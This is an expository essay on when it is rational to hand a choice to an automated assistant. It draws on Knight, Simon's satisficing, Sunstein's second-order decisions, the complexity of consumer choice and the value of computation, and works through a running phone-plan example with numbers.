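# When it is rational to delegate a choice to an algorithmic assistant

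## What does it mean to hand a decision to an assistant?

Delegating a decision means letting someone else make it and accepting the result. People have long delegated to spouses, doctors, stockbrokers and public agencies, and they now also delegate to software, which can choose a driving route, rebalance a pension fund, or compare insurance policies and buy one. The case for delegating rests on an old observation in economics that deciding well takes time and effort, and a better decision is not always worth them.

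Suppose a person has to choose between two plans, such as phone contracts. Plan A is familiar and worth 10 to her. Plan B is worth 13 if it suits her and 6 if it does not, and as far as she knows, the two cases are equally likely. She can find out whether it suits her by reading the terms and checking them against her own habits. The effort this takes is c, measured in the same unit as the plans' worth, so it can be subtracted from the worth of a plan.

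The user is the person whose decision it is and who bears its results. She can think, guess or delegate. Thinking means spending c to learn what plan B is worth, then taking the better plan. Guessing means choosing at once on what she already knows, which includes keeping a plan she already has. Delegating means letting an assistant choose for her. The assistant is the automated system that makes or carries out the choice, and the designer is the company or person who builds the assistant and sets its objective.

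In economics, an outcome's utility is its worth to the person choosing. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) defines an act's expected utility as the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. Plan A has an expected utility of 10, and plan B has 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 6 = 9.5. Under the standard theory, a chooser should take the act with the highest expected utility, so a user who guesses sensibly takes plan A.

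That guess is wrong half the time. Its error cost is the difference in value between the best available option and the chosen one. This is 3 if plan B would have been worth 13 and 0 if it would have been worth 6, so the average is 1.5. The decision cost is what the user gives up to reach a decision, which is c if she thinks it through. Guessing has almost no decision cost and an expected error cost of 1.5. Thinking has a decision cost of c and, if her inquiry is reliable, no error cost.

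### The argument for delegating

The idea that it can be rational not to work out the best choice goes back to a footnote in the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). The footnote discusses a boy picking berries, an example from Alfred Marshall's textbook, where the boy weighs the pleasure of more berries against the labour of gathering them. A real boy draws no curves and estimates no utilities, and Knight did not fault him for it. When working out the answer would take more effort than the answer is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". In another note, Knight explained that people eat bread until they are full because finding the ideal stopping point would take more effort than it saved. He counted "freedom from the bother of calculating" among the things people want most.

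The argument for delegation builds on that remark.

1. Deliberation has a price, and sometimes the price exceeds the value of the better choice it would produce.
2. A rational user takes the course that leaves her the most expected utility after she has subtracted the cost of deciding.
3. So where thinking costs more than it is worth, she should not think the choice through herself.
4. For some of these decisions an assistant would choose better than her guess, and the improvement is larger than the full cost of using it, including the fee, the setting up and any checking.
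5. So for those decisions she should delegate.

Suppose that c is 2, and that an assistant which always finds out the truth about plan B costs 0.5 to use. If the user thinks, she ends up with 13 half the time and 10 the other half, which leaves her with 11.5 − 2 = 9.5 on average. Guessing leaves her with 10, and delegating leaves her with 11.5 − 0.5 = 11. Delegating can also be the best choice when Knight's condition does not hold. If c were 1, thinking would leave her with 10.5, which is better than guessing but still worse than delegating.

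Knight's remark supports only the first three premises, and those support guessing just as much as delegating. The case for delegating rather than guessing depends on the fourth premise. That premise is a claim about a particular assistant and a particular kind of decision, and it doesn't follow from the fact that thinking takes effort.

The remark also seems contradictory, since read literally it means that it can be rational to act irrationally. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, David Thorstad (2022) removes the contradiction by assessing the way a person decides separately from the act that results. A person can be rational in choosing a quick way to decide, even if it leads her to an act she had good reason to avoid. Similarly, a user may be right to delegate a choice and still end up with the worse plan. A single good or bad pick by the assistant therefore neither confirms nor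 refutes the argument.

### Satisficing

Knight's user still has to weigh the effort of thinking against its benefit. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), doubted that people can do even that. The "economic man" of standard theory attaches a value to every possible outcome, ranks them consistently and knows how likely each one is. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, or that they could. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing power people actually have. This idea is called bounded rationality, a phrase that first appeared in Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*, according to Competition Policy International.

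Simon's main example is a person selling a house. The seller settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that is good enough, without considering whether a better one might come later. This threshold, the seller's aspiration level, goes up when good offers are easy to find and down when they are not. In a second article, in 1956, Simon named this way of choosing "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice". Satisficing can greatly reduce the search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and that a player who looks only for a clearly good line can get by with examining fewer than a hundred.

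A user with an aspiration level of 9 takes plan A straight away. A user with an aspiration level of 12 rejects plan A, investigates plan B, and falls back on plan A if plan B turns out to be worth 6. Neither user compares c with anything, so the second will investigate even when c is 5.

Simon had an answer to this apparent defect. The best acceptance price for the house on any given day equals what the seller could expect to get by refusing and pricing optimally from then on, but calculating it requires almost complete information about future offers. A seller without that information starts high, watches the bids and adjusts. More generally, people do not know what they must give up to discover better alternatives, which Simon called the central argument of the article.

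This is a problem for the second premise above. A user who cannot say what c is cannot verify that delegating beats thinking (deciding how much thinking is worthwhile is itself a hard problem). Like the seller, she can delegate a few decisions, look at the results, and adjust. This should work tolerably well for groceries but badly for a mortgage, which she may take out only once and whose faults may take ten years to show.

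Satisficing can also miss better options. Thorstad imagines someone who wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. This person turns down an excellent $100 room six miles away and books a barely adequate one for almost $150. An assistant that filters by stated requirements will do the same, and the user may never learn that the better room existed.

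### Strategies for avoiding decisions

The house seller considers each offer as it comes, but people also arrange matters in advance so that they won't have to decide, or so that deciding will be easier. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, call the choice of such a strategy a second-order decision. The strategies differ in how many mistakes they produce and in who has to do the thinking, and when. Sunstein (2023), in a later chapter also titled *Second-Order Decisions*, sorts eight of them by how much thought they need before the moment of choice and how much at that moment. Here is how they apply to phone plans.

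| Strategy | Example | Where the burden falls |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Always take the cheapest plan | Before the decision |
| Presumption | Keep the current plan unless a strong reason to change turns up | Mostly before |
| Standard | Do not pay "too much" | Partly before, partly at the time |
| Routine | Renew the same plan every January | Before |
| Small steps | Try plan B for a month | Little at either time |
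| Picking | Toss a coin | Little at either time |
| Heuristic | Take whatever plan a colleague has | Little at either time |
| Delegation | Let someone else choose | On the delegate, at the time |

Sunstein recommends choosing whichever of rules, small steps, picking or delegation has the lowest sum of decision costs and error costs. Rules do well when there are many similar decisions and planning matters, because the time saved makes up for the occasional bad result. Small steps suit someone who knows little and fears unpleasant surprises, if the steps are reversible. Picking is fine when the options are about equally good. A diner who likes six of the thirty dishes on a menu may as well order any of the six. Delegation makes sense when the user is badly placed to decide and a trustworthy delegate with enough time and expertise is available.

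Sunstein adds that this "sum" is only a figure of speech. Making a decision can take time and money, and it can also involve boredom, anxiety, guilt and expected regret, which can't all be measured on a single scale. People also sometimes want to make a decision themselves even though someone else would make it better. The comparison of plans A and B leaves all this out by using a single unit, which is a reasonable simplification for phone contracts but not for a decision about medical treatment.

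Unlike the other strategies, delegation may not reduce the total amount of thinking, because the user passes the work to someone else. She also has to decide whether to delegate and to whom, which Sunstein notes can be burdensome enough to rule delegation out. But the delegate may find the decision easy. A spouse who knows about cars, for example, can choose one with little effort, so the burden is low for everybody. Much of the appeal of an automated assistant is the prospect that delegation will usually be this easy.

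The assistant also has to decide somehow, and may use any strategy in the table. It might examine every contract on the market, follow a crude rule, or take the first acceptable plan on a list that someone else has ordered. In each case, the user sees only the plan she has been signed up for.

### Advice, veto and full delegation

Handing over a decision is a matter of degree. Sunstein describes a wide range of relationships, from a mere consultant to a delegate with final and irreversible power to choose. For automated assistants, a useful middle case is one where the assistant chooses but the user can block the choice before it takes effect.

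When the assistant only advises, it reports that plan B is worth 13 and recommends it, and the user decides. She avoids most of the research, but she still has to read the recommendation, judge it and act on it. Strictly speaking, she has not delegated anything. But a user who accepts every recommendation unread has, in practice, given the assistant the power to decide.

If the user has a veto, the assistant selects plan B, tells her, and switches her over on Friday unless she objects. If she says nothing, she gets plan B, whereas under advice she would have kept her current plan. Deciding takes her only a glance at a message, but she is also less protected, because using the veto well means recognising a bad choice, which may require the very research she was trying to avoid. A veto therefore works well against obviously wrong choices, such as a contract for the wrong country, but much less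 well against a plan worth 6 when she could have had one worth 10.

With full delegation, the assistant switches the plan and the user learns of the change from the bill, if at all. She can still dismiss the assistant. Sunstein observes that a delegator usually keeps that power, and that a human delegate's knowledge of it may be enough to prevent mistakes. But dismissal only affects future decisions, so it does not undo a two-year contract.

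One assistant can work at all three levels. The user might let it switch among plans under a set price, require it to notify her of switches above that price, and ask only for its advice on plans with a long commitment. The assistant's discretion is the range of choices it may make without asking. Wider discretion saves the user more trouble but exposes her to larger errors.

### How an assistant differs from a wise friend

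Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit illustrate delegation with someone who decides to ask "my wise friend John", who will know how to handle the question. Asking what John thinks is closer to advice, so the two are easy to confuse. Some of the worries about relying on John are weaker when software replaces him. John may resent the work, and Sunstein discusses at some length the unfairness of loading decisions onto a friend or a wife. Other differences make the software a worse choice, or have both advantages and disadvantages.

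John may be careless, or may have a cousin who sells phone contracts, but no company decided what he would aim at when he gives his opinion. An assistant's designer has interests of its own. If it earns a commission on plan B, it profits from an assistant that leans towards plan B, and the user is worse off whenever plan B turns out to be worth 6. Steering is bias of this kind, which serves the designer or a paying third party and harms the user. Human agents can have divided loyalties too, but a user can often guess at a friend's motives because she has known him for years. She has no such history to help her guess which commissions a company earns.

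John also advises only a handful of people, while a single assistant may choose for millions. Knight wasn't worried about individual errors because he expected them to cancel out, so that the market would behave as if everyone had calculated precisely. That is plausible when a million people guess separately, but not when they all use one system that undervalues plan B, because then they all err in the same direction. Scale also makes small distortions worth introducing. A bias that loses each user 0.1 per decision is too small for her to notice, but over ten million decisions the losses total a million.

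John's patience runs out, so people save him for questions that matter. An assistant takes effort mostly at the start, when the user has to choose one, tell it what she wants and give it access to her accounts. Say this effort is equivalent to a loss of 5, each decision after that adds a loss of 0.1, and each saves her the 1.5 she would lose by guessing. She is behind after three decisions and ahead after the fourth. Once the assistant is set up, it is rational for her to delegate any choice in which it improves on her guess by more than 0.1, including many she would never think of taking to a friend.

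## Why can a person not simply work out the best choice?

A user choosing between plans A and B has only two options, and her only difficulty is finding out what plan B is worth. Most purchases involve combinations of products, though, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. If a shop sells n products and she either buys or leaves each one, she can choose from 2ⁿ different bundles. Ten products make 1,024 bundles and twenty make just over a million. Thirty make about 1.07 billion, which would take her 34 years to consider at one per second without a break.

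She can't avoid this by judging each product separately if she has one budget for all of them, or if having one changes how much another is worth to her. A large data allowance, for example, is worth less to someone who also buys home internet.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) give an example in *The complexity of the consumer problem*. John buys a latte and a newspaper every morning for slightly over $3, then takes public transport to work. He dislikes public transport but thinks he can't afford a car. His friend Mary has just bought a small one, financed at $99 a month. John knows about such loans and says he couldn't spare another $99. Mary points out that he could if he gave up the latte and the newspaper, and John buys the car.

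Mary told him no new facts. He already knew the prices, and he had brought up the transport problem himself. He had never asked himself whether he preferred the car to the coffee. A person who had maximised his utility over everything he could afford would not change his plans when a friend mentioned one of the options.

Working out the best choice gets harder as income grows. A graduate student on $25,000 a year has little left after rent and food, and can sensibly weigh another concert against another pair of jeans. When she becomes an assistant professor, her tastes may hardly change, but she can afford far more combinations of purchases than she can picture.

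### What makes the problem hard

A problem can have many options and still be easy to solve. Even a small road map contains a huge number of routes between two towns, yet a navigation program finds the shortest one almost instantly because it can rule out most routes without checking each one. Shopping would be just as easy if a similar shortcut existed.

Computer scientists call a problem easy if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a method that fast can check a proposed solution. Some problems in NP are "NP-complete", meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method despite much effort, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this belief, written P ≠ NP, is unproved.

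Gilboa and colleagues show that the consumer's problem is NP-complete when goods come in whole units. In their simplest version, a consumer wants to make calls, send texts, read e-mail, play music and so on. Each gadget on sale has a price and does some of these things. Her utility is 1 if the gadgets she buys together do everything on her list, and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether she can reach a utility of 1 within her budget is the same problem as COVER, a well-known NP-complete problem.

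The result also holds for the smoother utility functions of standard economics. Suppose every gadget costs 1 and her budget is t. For each function on her list, count the gadgets she buys that perform it, and let her utility be the product of these counts. If she lacks one function, its count is zero, and so is her utility. She can therefore reach a utility of at least 1 only if t gadgets or fewer cover the whole list. A quick way to tell whether she can reach that utility, for every budget and every range of gadgets, would also be a quick way to solve COVER.

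Because the problem is in NP, a good bundle can be easy to recognise even when it is hard to find, which is why Mary could help. Gilboa and colleagues expect households to copy each other for this reason. A household that lacks only a good idea can get it from a single neighbour. Bossaerts (2026) observes in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* that people approach hard problems in different ways, so they have much to gain from communicating. Some market designs seem to help them a great deal.

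But recognising an improvement is much easier than recognising the best option. Although John can confirm that the car is better than the coffee, he can't confirm that nothing is better than the car. He would have the same problem with any bundle an assistant proposed to him.

A computer does not remove the difficulty either. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a consumer who leaves her future purchases to a program. It would keep track of the whole budget and temptation would not affect it, but she could not assume that it would solve NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as NP-complete problems) optimally. She might have to give it shortcuts that people use, such as dividing the budget into broad categories like housing and food, and then into smaller ones. This shortcut explains some odd behaviour, such as buying an item as a birthday present but refusing to buy the same item on an ordinary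 day, because the two purchases come out of different budgets.

### Choosing one thing at a time

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks what a person's preferences must be like if she can always satisfy them in a reasonable time. The person faces risky choices with many parts, as an investor with dozens of assets does. "Reasonable" means that the time she needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the description of her options.

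Take an investor who does not care which asset a given dollar comes from. If P ≠ NP, Camara proves, she can maximise expected utility in reasonable time only if her utility is a sum with one term for each asset:

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

An investor whose utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each holding, can decide on each holding without looking at the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. This condition is very restrictive because most investors care about their total income, and for someone who cares only about the total, the sum form implies indifference to risk. She would value an even chance of $2,000 or nothing as much as a certain $1,000. An investor who cares about her total income and dislikes risk therefore has preferences that no fast method can always satisfy.

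The condition is somewhat looser when the parts are not interchangeable. Camara's example is a consumer who is choosing where to live, whether to buy sunscreen and whether to buy a winter coat. She can work out what she would buy in each place and only then choose the place. This works as long as not too many of the decisions affect one another. (The proof for this case needs a stronger unproved assumption than P ≠ NP.)

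Camara shows that for many aims that do not fit these forms, no fast method that respects the axioms of expected utility can guarantee a person any fixed share of the best attainable result, however small. Other fast methods guarantee at least half of the best result, but their choices do not maximise expected utility for any utility function. A person with such aims may therefore do better, by her own standards, with rules that an observer would call irrational. Knight's remark about rational irrationality rested on the effort of calculating, but here the same conclusion follows from limits on what any calculation can achieve in the time available.

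People often bracket their choices narrowly, deciding each one separately. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) tested this with investments, the division of money between people, and a shopping task in which the experimenters set the value of each bundle. Between 40% and 43% of subjects behaved consistently with narrow bracketing, and at most 15% behaved consistently with broad bracketing, which means considering all their choices together. When each subject was assigned to the model that best described their behavior, 73% were classed as narrow bracketers and 14% as broad ones. People would behave this way if the full problem were too hard, but also if it never occurred to them to combine the choices.

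### The limits of worst-case results

Theorems about NP-completeness concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every version of the consumer's problem, but some method might still solve nearly all the versions that people face. Camara responds to this objection in *Tractable Choice* with a method that takes one minute on 99% of problems and a year on the remaining 1%. A person without a year to spare can run it for a minute and, if it has not finished, pick something inferior. Camara agrees that this may be perfectly reasonable, but it isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time. This distinction defends the theorem but matters little to a user, who can accept a method that fails on one purchase in a hundred if the failures are small.

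The results also depend on the form in which a person knows her preferences. If she had a table of every bundle's utility, she could scan it for the highest number, and the work would grow only in proportion to the size of the table. But the table for thirty products would have over a billion rows. Gilboa and colleagues think people more plausibly work out a bundle's value from what the products do, and their proof assumes a formula of that kind. Some formulas are trivial to maximise. For example, a person who wants only as much of product 1 as possible spends her whole budget on it.

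However, Camara also discusses an earlier theorem by Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman. They showed in 2011 that if any utility function can explain a finite record of someone's purchases, then one that is easy to maximise can explain it too. So even a perfectly consistent record is no evidence that a shopper has solved a hard problem.

The choice between plans A and B is hard for a different reason. There are only two options, so all the effort goes into finding out what plan B is worth. Gilboa and colleagues distinguish these two sources of difficulty. John could have thought of the car without leaving his armchair, but a person who doesn't know whether she would enjoy something has to go and find out. Real purchases usually involve some of both, and both take time that she could use for something else.

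### What further thought is worth

Even when a person could work out the best choice, the result may not justify the work. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a formula for deciding this. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a modern version, which in slightly simplified notation is:

VOC(t, b) = E[max E(U | b′) − max E(U | b)] − cost(t)

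VOC is the value of computation, t is a piece of thinking, b is what the user believes now, and b′ is what she will believe afterwards. max E(U | b) is the expected utility of the act that looks best to her now. She can't know in advance what she will come to believe, so the outer E averages over the possibilities. The part before the last minus sign is the value of thinking. She should keep thinking while some piece of thinking has a positive VOC, and act when none does.

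In the phone plan example, plan A looks best now, with an average value of 10. Reading the terms raises the average to 11.5, before subtracting the cost of reading, c. The value of thinking is therefore 11.5 − 10 = 1.5, so reading the terms is worthwhile only if c is below 1.5.

*Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) had described the same balance as the improvement in the expected result minus the loss from the additional computation. Horvitz argued that delay can do so much harm that a rough method has a higher expected value than a complete analysis. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) added an upper limit on the gain from thinking, the expected value of perfect computation, which is what a reasoner would gain if it could complete all its thinking instantly. For the phone plans this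 limit is 1.5, so a user who knows that any thinking would lose her more than that can skip it.

Usually she can also think a little before choosing. Suppose she can skim the terms to judge whether plan B suits her, and her judgement is right 80% of the time. If she judges that it does, plan B has an expected utility of 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 6 = 11.6, and she takes it. If not, she takes plan A. On average she gets 10.8, so the skim is worth 0.8. After subtracting 0.3 for the effort of skimming, she is 0.5 better off. A full reading would leave her only 0.3 better off, after subtracting 1.2 for the effort. Once she has skimmed, a full reading would add at most another 0.8, which is less than the 1.2 she would have to subtract, so she should stop.

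Thinking is valuable only if it might change what she does. A skim that is right only 55% of the time therefore has no value. Even after a favourable verdict, plan B has an expected utility of only 9.85, so she would take plan A whatever the verdict.

Horvitz and colleagues applied these ideas to a decision in intensive care. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing, and the staff must decide whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and they wait, she may go into cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, the ventilator may mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. Ventilation is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a certain threshold.

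Their program calculated upper and lower bounds on probabilities of this kind from a network of 37 linked medical variables. In a typical run, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. The complete calculation had 144 parts at roughly 12 seconds each, or nearly half an hour. Once both bounds lie on the same side of the threshold, the staff know what to do, and further precision is useless. In the sample cases, this could happen well before the program finished.

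The formula also works for software that has to limit how much it reasons. De Sabbata and colleagues trained three small language models on reasoning that made the right answer more likely, with a penalty for length. The models produced 20–37% less text than they did under two other methods, and were at least as accurate.

A person may not have the inputs the formula needs. The user in the phone plan example knows that plan B is worth either 13 or 6, with equal probability. But John could not have estimated the value of thinking about a car, because it had not occurred to him that a car was an option.

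### Fredkin's paradox

The physicist Edward Fredkin noticed that the closer two options are in appeal, the harder it is to choose between them and the less the choice matters. A person may therefore spend the most time on her least important decisions.

If plan B were instead worth either 10.1 or 9.8, with equal chance, thinking would get her 10.1 half the time and plan A's 10 the other half. That is an average gain of 0.05, a thirtieth of the earlier gain. The contract is still just as long, and weighing such small differences may take her even longer, so she should take plan A without working out which is better.

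A close call is worth little thought if she knows that the plans are nearly the same, but a lot of thought if they only look the same because she knows so little about them. The original plans look almost equal, at 10 and 9.5, yet thinking about them is worth 1.5. Let p be the chance that plan B is worth 13 rather than 6. When p is below 4/7, she would guess plan A, and thinking gains her 3 with probability p, so it is worth 3p. When p is above 4/7, she would guess plan B, and thinking saves her 4 with probability 1 − p, so it is worth 4(1 − p). The value of thinking is highest, at about 1.71, when p is exactly 4/7, where the two plans have the same expected utility.

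Experiments on decision time have led to opposite conclusions for much the same reason. In 2009 Christopher Chabris and colleagues timed people as they made 27 choices between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later, with real payments at stake. They assumed that people start with a rough idea of what each option is worth and improve it by thinking. If so, thinking longer makes sense when the options seem close, because a first impression is then more likely to be wrong. Their model accounted for 54% of the variation in average decision time, and they concluded that people spend roughly as long on decisions as a cost-benefit analysis would justify.

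Bastiaan Oud, Ian Krajbich and colleagues argued in 2016 that when options are close in value, picking the better one brings little extra reward, so a person with limited time should spend less of it on such choices. Their subjects did the reverse and spent too long on them. When the experimenters cut them off for taking too long, the subjects made better use of their time.

The second experiment provides stronger evidence. Slow responses to close choices could come from either carefully weighing pros and cons or continuing to think until one option feels better. But the interruption would not have helped people who already divided their time well. Laboratory choices are small and repetitive, though, so the result is a better guide to buying groceries than to choosing a mortgage.

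### Deciding whether to think

A more basic objection to the whole approach is that using the formula also takes thought, because the user has to estimate the value and cost of thinking. To decide whether that estimate is worth making, she would need another estimate, and so on without end. The problem is practical as well as philosophical. Horvitz and colleagues warn that a program that keeps calculating the value of further computation can use up significant resources on that calculation alone.

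In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox".

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) quotes this passage and tries to show that no paradox follows. Economists often model limited rationality by supposing that a person weighs the effort of deciding against the benefit and then uses the best procedure. This looks inconsistent. If she can't find the best act because the search takes too much effort, why should she be able to find the best procedure?

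Suppose a person can choose either $100 or a prize that pays $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime, in which case it pays nothing. The number is written down in front of her, so in a sense she has all the information, but she doesn't know what the second option is worth. Lipman treats her as uncertain about it. Before choosing, she can try to work out whether the number is prime, or look for an approximation. She may not know how long these methods take or whether her calculator can handle them, so she might first buy a book of algorithms, and she may be unsure about the book as well.

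Lipman turns this into a sequence that starts with the acts open to her, adds every procedure for choosing among them, then every procedure for choosing among those procedures, and so on. Lipman aims to reach a set of options that no longer grows because it already contains every way she could reduce her uncertainty about the options in it. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point.

In general, the sequence does not reach a fixed point after any finite number of steps, or even after all the finite steps together. The person could adopt a procedure that makes one calculation from the first level, then one that only becomes available at the second level, then one from the third, and so on forever. No finite level contains that procedure. Lipman therefore continues the sequence beyond the finite levels, using transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to count past infinity. A long enough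 sequence always reaches a fixed point, provided there is some limit (which may be infinite) to how many aspects of her uncertainty a single calculation can draw on.

At the fixed point, further levels add nothing to the description of the person's situation, and Lipman reasonably assumes that she takes whichever option seems best to her. The economist, not the person, works through the levels in order to describe her situation completely.

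This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does little to help someone choose a phone contract. The proof shows that a complete description exists, but not how to construct it. It also takes her impressions of her options as given, and they may be badly mistaken. Lipman leaves open where the impressions come from, and suspects that even the order of the options matters. A person with 45,000 options will probably notice if the first is worse than the second, but may well choose the first if the better option is 20,000th on the list.

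In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Hanti Lin asks what makes it rational to stop deliberating, as people do at some point in ordinary life. Lin answers that deliberation has to end after finitely many steps, and that a person is justified in ending it once another round no longer looks clearly better than one of the acts already open to her. For instance, if c seems to be around 1.5, the user can't tell whether reading the terms is worthwhile, but she can keep plan A without finding out.

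People can follow this advice, whereas they could never complete an infinite sequence. But it depends on how things look to the person at the time, so a user who doesn't know that contracts can contain exit fees will see no reason to think further and will stop too soon.

Thorstad doubts that real people face the infinite sequence. Each additional level takes more effort to think through than the last and soon adds very little. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping at an option that is good enough, but that does not help either. Someone has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to look at the options, and those decisions can also take thought.

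Thorstad's own solution extends the separation between an act and the way of deciding on it to every level of deliberation. At each level, the rational option is the one with the highest expected utility. Each level is a separate problem, and a person does not need to solve them all at once. She probably faces only the first few, because people can't deliberate about deliberation at every level. Even if she did face a twelfth level, the rational response there might be to do nothing. She also doesn't have to calculate anything to manage the level above her choice, because doubt is often enough to make her look again.

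Knight's puzzle of rational irrationality can also arise when people decide how much to think. In a well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, many intelligent people answer 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. They may still be managing their thinking quite well, because the only sure way to catch every such slip is to double-check every quick answer, and that would take more effort than avoiding the slips is worth.

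Herbert Simon later called behaviour "procedurally rational" when it results from appropriate deliberation. Extending this idea to decisions about how much to deliberate would make the answer of 10 cents rational if it was sensible not to double-check it. Thorstad rejects this because people normally retract such answers when they learn they are wrong. It is more accurate to call the policy on checking rational and the answer irrational. Another option is to lower the standard and call any good enough act rational, but then a person selling a house could rationally turn down a higher offer that involved no extra time or risk.

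Keeping the levels apart stops the regress from leaving people with nothing rational to do, but it doesn't settle how much they should think. By Thorstad's standard, the rational way of deciding is the one with the highest expected utility, even if the person can't identify it. A user who accepts all this still has to rely on rough judgement to decide whether to read the terms of plan B.

### Deciding once for many choices

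Delegation does not remove this difficulty, because deciding whether to delegate also takes thought. The formula for the value of computation applies to that decision too, and the answer depends heavily on how many choices the decision covers.

Suppose she is considering an assistant that handles contracts. As far as she knows, it is equally likely to leave her 1 better off per contract than guessing or 2 worse off. If she delegated without looking into it, she would lose 0.5 per contract on average, so for now she is better off guessing. Finding out which kind of assistant it is would leave her 3 worse off, but she could then delegate only if it is the better kind, which would gain her an average of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 per contract. If she has only one contract to choose, she should not bother. She breaks even at six contracts, and with thirty she would gain 15, five times what she gives up to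 find out.

Horvitz and colleagues suggest that when a computer would take too long to work out the value of further computation in the middle of a decision, it can do the analysis beforehand. It can run simulated cases while it is idle, record how quickly each method gets results, and consult the record when a real case arrives. Similarly, a user can set aside an evening to decide which purchases to delegate, so that she doesn't have to reconsider at every renewal.

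She still faces the regress, but once instead of thirty times. In exchange, she accepts a decision that fits the typical contract but may not fit every one. This is worthwhile if the contracts are similar and none matters very much. If one of the thirty is a mortgage, what she learned about the assistant from phone plans may not apply to it, and a mistake could cost her more than she gains on all the others. She should decide about the mortgage separately.

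## When does delegating beat both thinking and guessing?

An assistant has to do better than both thinking and guessing, because the user can still guess when thinking isn't worth the effort. Suppose the terms of plan B are so long and obscure that c is 50. She would be foolish to read them, but she can still choose plan A, which is worth 10 to her, so an assistant that left her with 9.8 would make her worse off.

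### The test for phone plans

Real assistants make mistakes and take some effort to use. Let e be the probability that the assistant picks the wrong plan, and let d be what the user gives up to instruct it and check its work, in the same unit as c. If plan B is worth 13, a wrong pick gives her plan A, which is worth 3 less. If plan B is worth 6, a wrong pick gives her plan B, which is worth 4 less than plan A. The two cases are equally likely, so if the assistant errs equally often in both, she loses an average of 3.5 per mistake.

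If she got the better plan every time without any effort, she would average 11.5. Guessing leaves her 1.5 short of that, which is also the value of thinking. Thinking leaves her c short, and delegating leaves her 3.5e + d short. Delegating is therefore best when

3.5e + d < min(1.5, c)

where min(1.5, c) is the smaller of the two numbers.

An assistant that is wrong one time in ten (e = 0.1), with d at 0.3, leaves her 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65 short. That is better than guessing, and better than thinking once c exceeds 0.65. An assistant that is wrong four times in ten, with the same d, leaves her 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7 short. She should never delegate to it, however costly thinking is, because guessing leaves her only 1.5 short. Here is what she ends up with on average, after subtracting the effort:

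| c | Thinking | Guessing | Delegating, e = 0.1 | Delegating, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 10 | 10.85 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 10 | 10.85 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 10 | 10.85 | 9.8 |

Once c is above 1.5, raising it further doesn't affect whether she should delegate. She has already given up on thinking, so the assistant only has to choose better than she would by guessing. If a company sells an assistant by pointing out how complicated phone contracts have become, it has shown that people should not read them, but not that its product chooses well. Complicated contracts may also lead the assistant to make more mistakes.

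Her guess is better than a coin toss, which would leave her with 9.75 on average, because it draws on what she already knows about the two plans. Even an assistant that took no effort to use would have to be right more than 57% of the time to beat her guess. An assistant with a 60% success rate is therefore useless to her once the effort of using it is counted.

The overall error rate can also mislead when the assistant makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. An assistant that always picks plan A and one that always picks plan B are each wrong half the time, but the first leaves her 1.5 short, the same as her own guess, while the second leaves her 2 short because its mistakes are larger.

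She can also skim the terms instead of reading them in full. The skim in the earlier example is right 80% of the time and takes 0.3 of effort, which leaves her 1 short. If c is 1.2, an assistant with e = 0.25 and d = 0.3 leaves her 1.175 short, which is better than guessing or reading in full but worse than skimming the terms herself.

### Checking the assistant's work

The numbers e and d are linked because checking takes effort and catches mistakes. The user therefore has to decide whether to check and for how long.

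*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task personally, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. In the paper's illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure loses 6, so the worker's greater reliability is worth 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 per task. If the effort of doing the task outweighs that gain, the worker does better to hand it over unchecked, so an assistant can be worth using even when it is less reliable than the user.

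Whether a worker should check the assistant's output depends on how well they spot errors, since someone who rarely notices them gains little from checking. Huang and colleagues show that a small difference in skill can change whether a worker should check. A worker near the threshold where the best choice changes does about equally well either way, but an employer who bears the results of the mistakes may see a sudden drop in quality.

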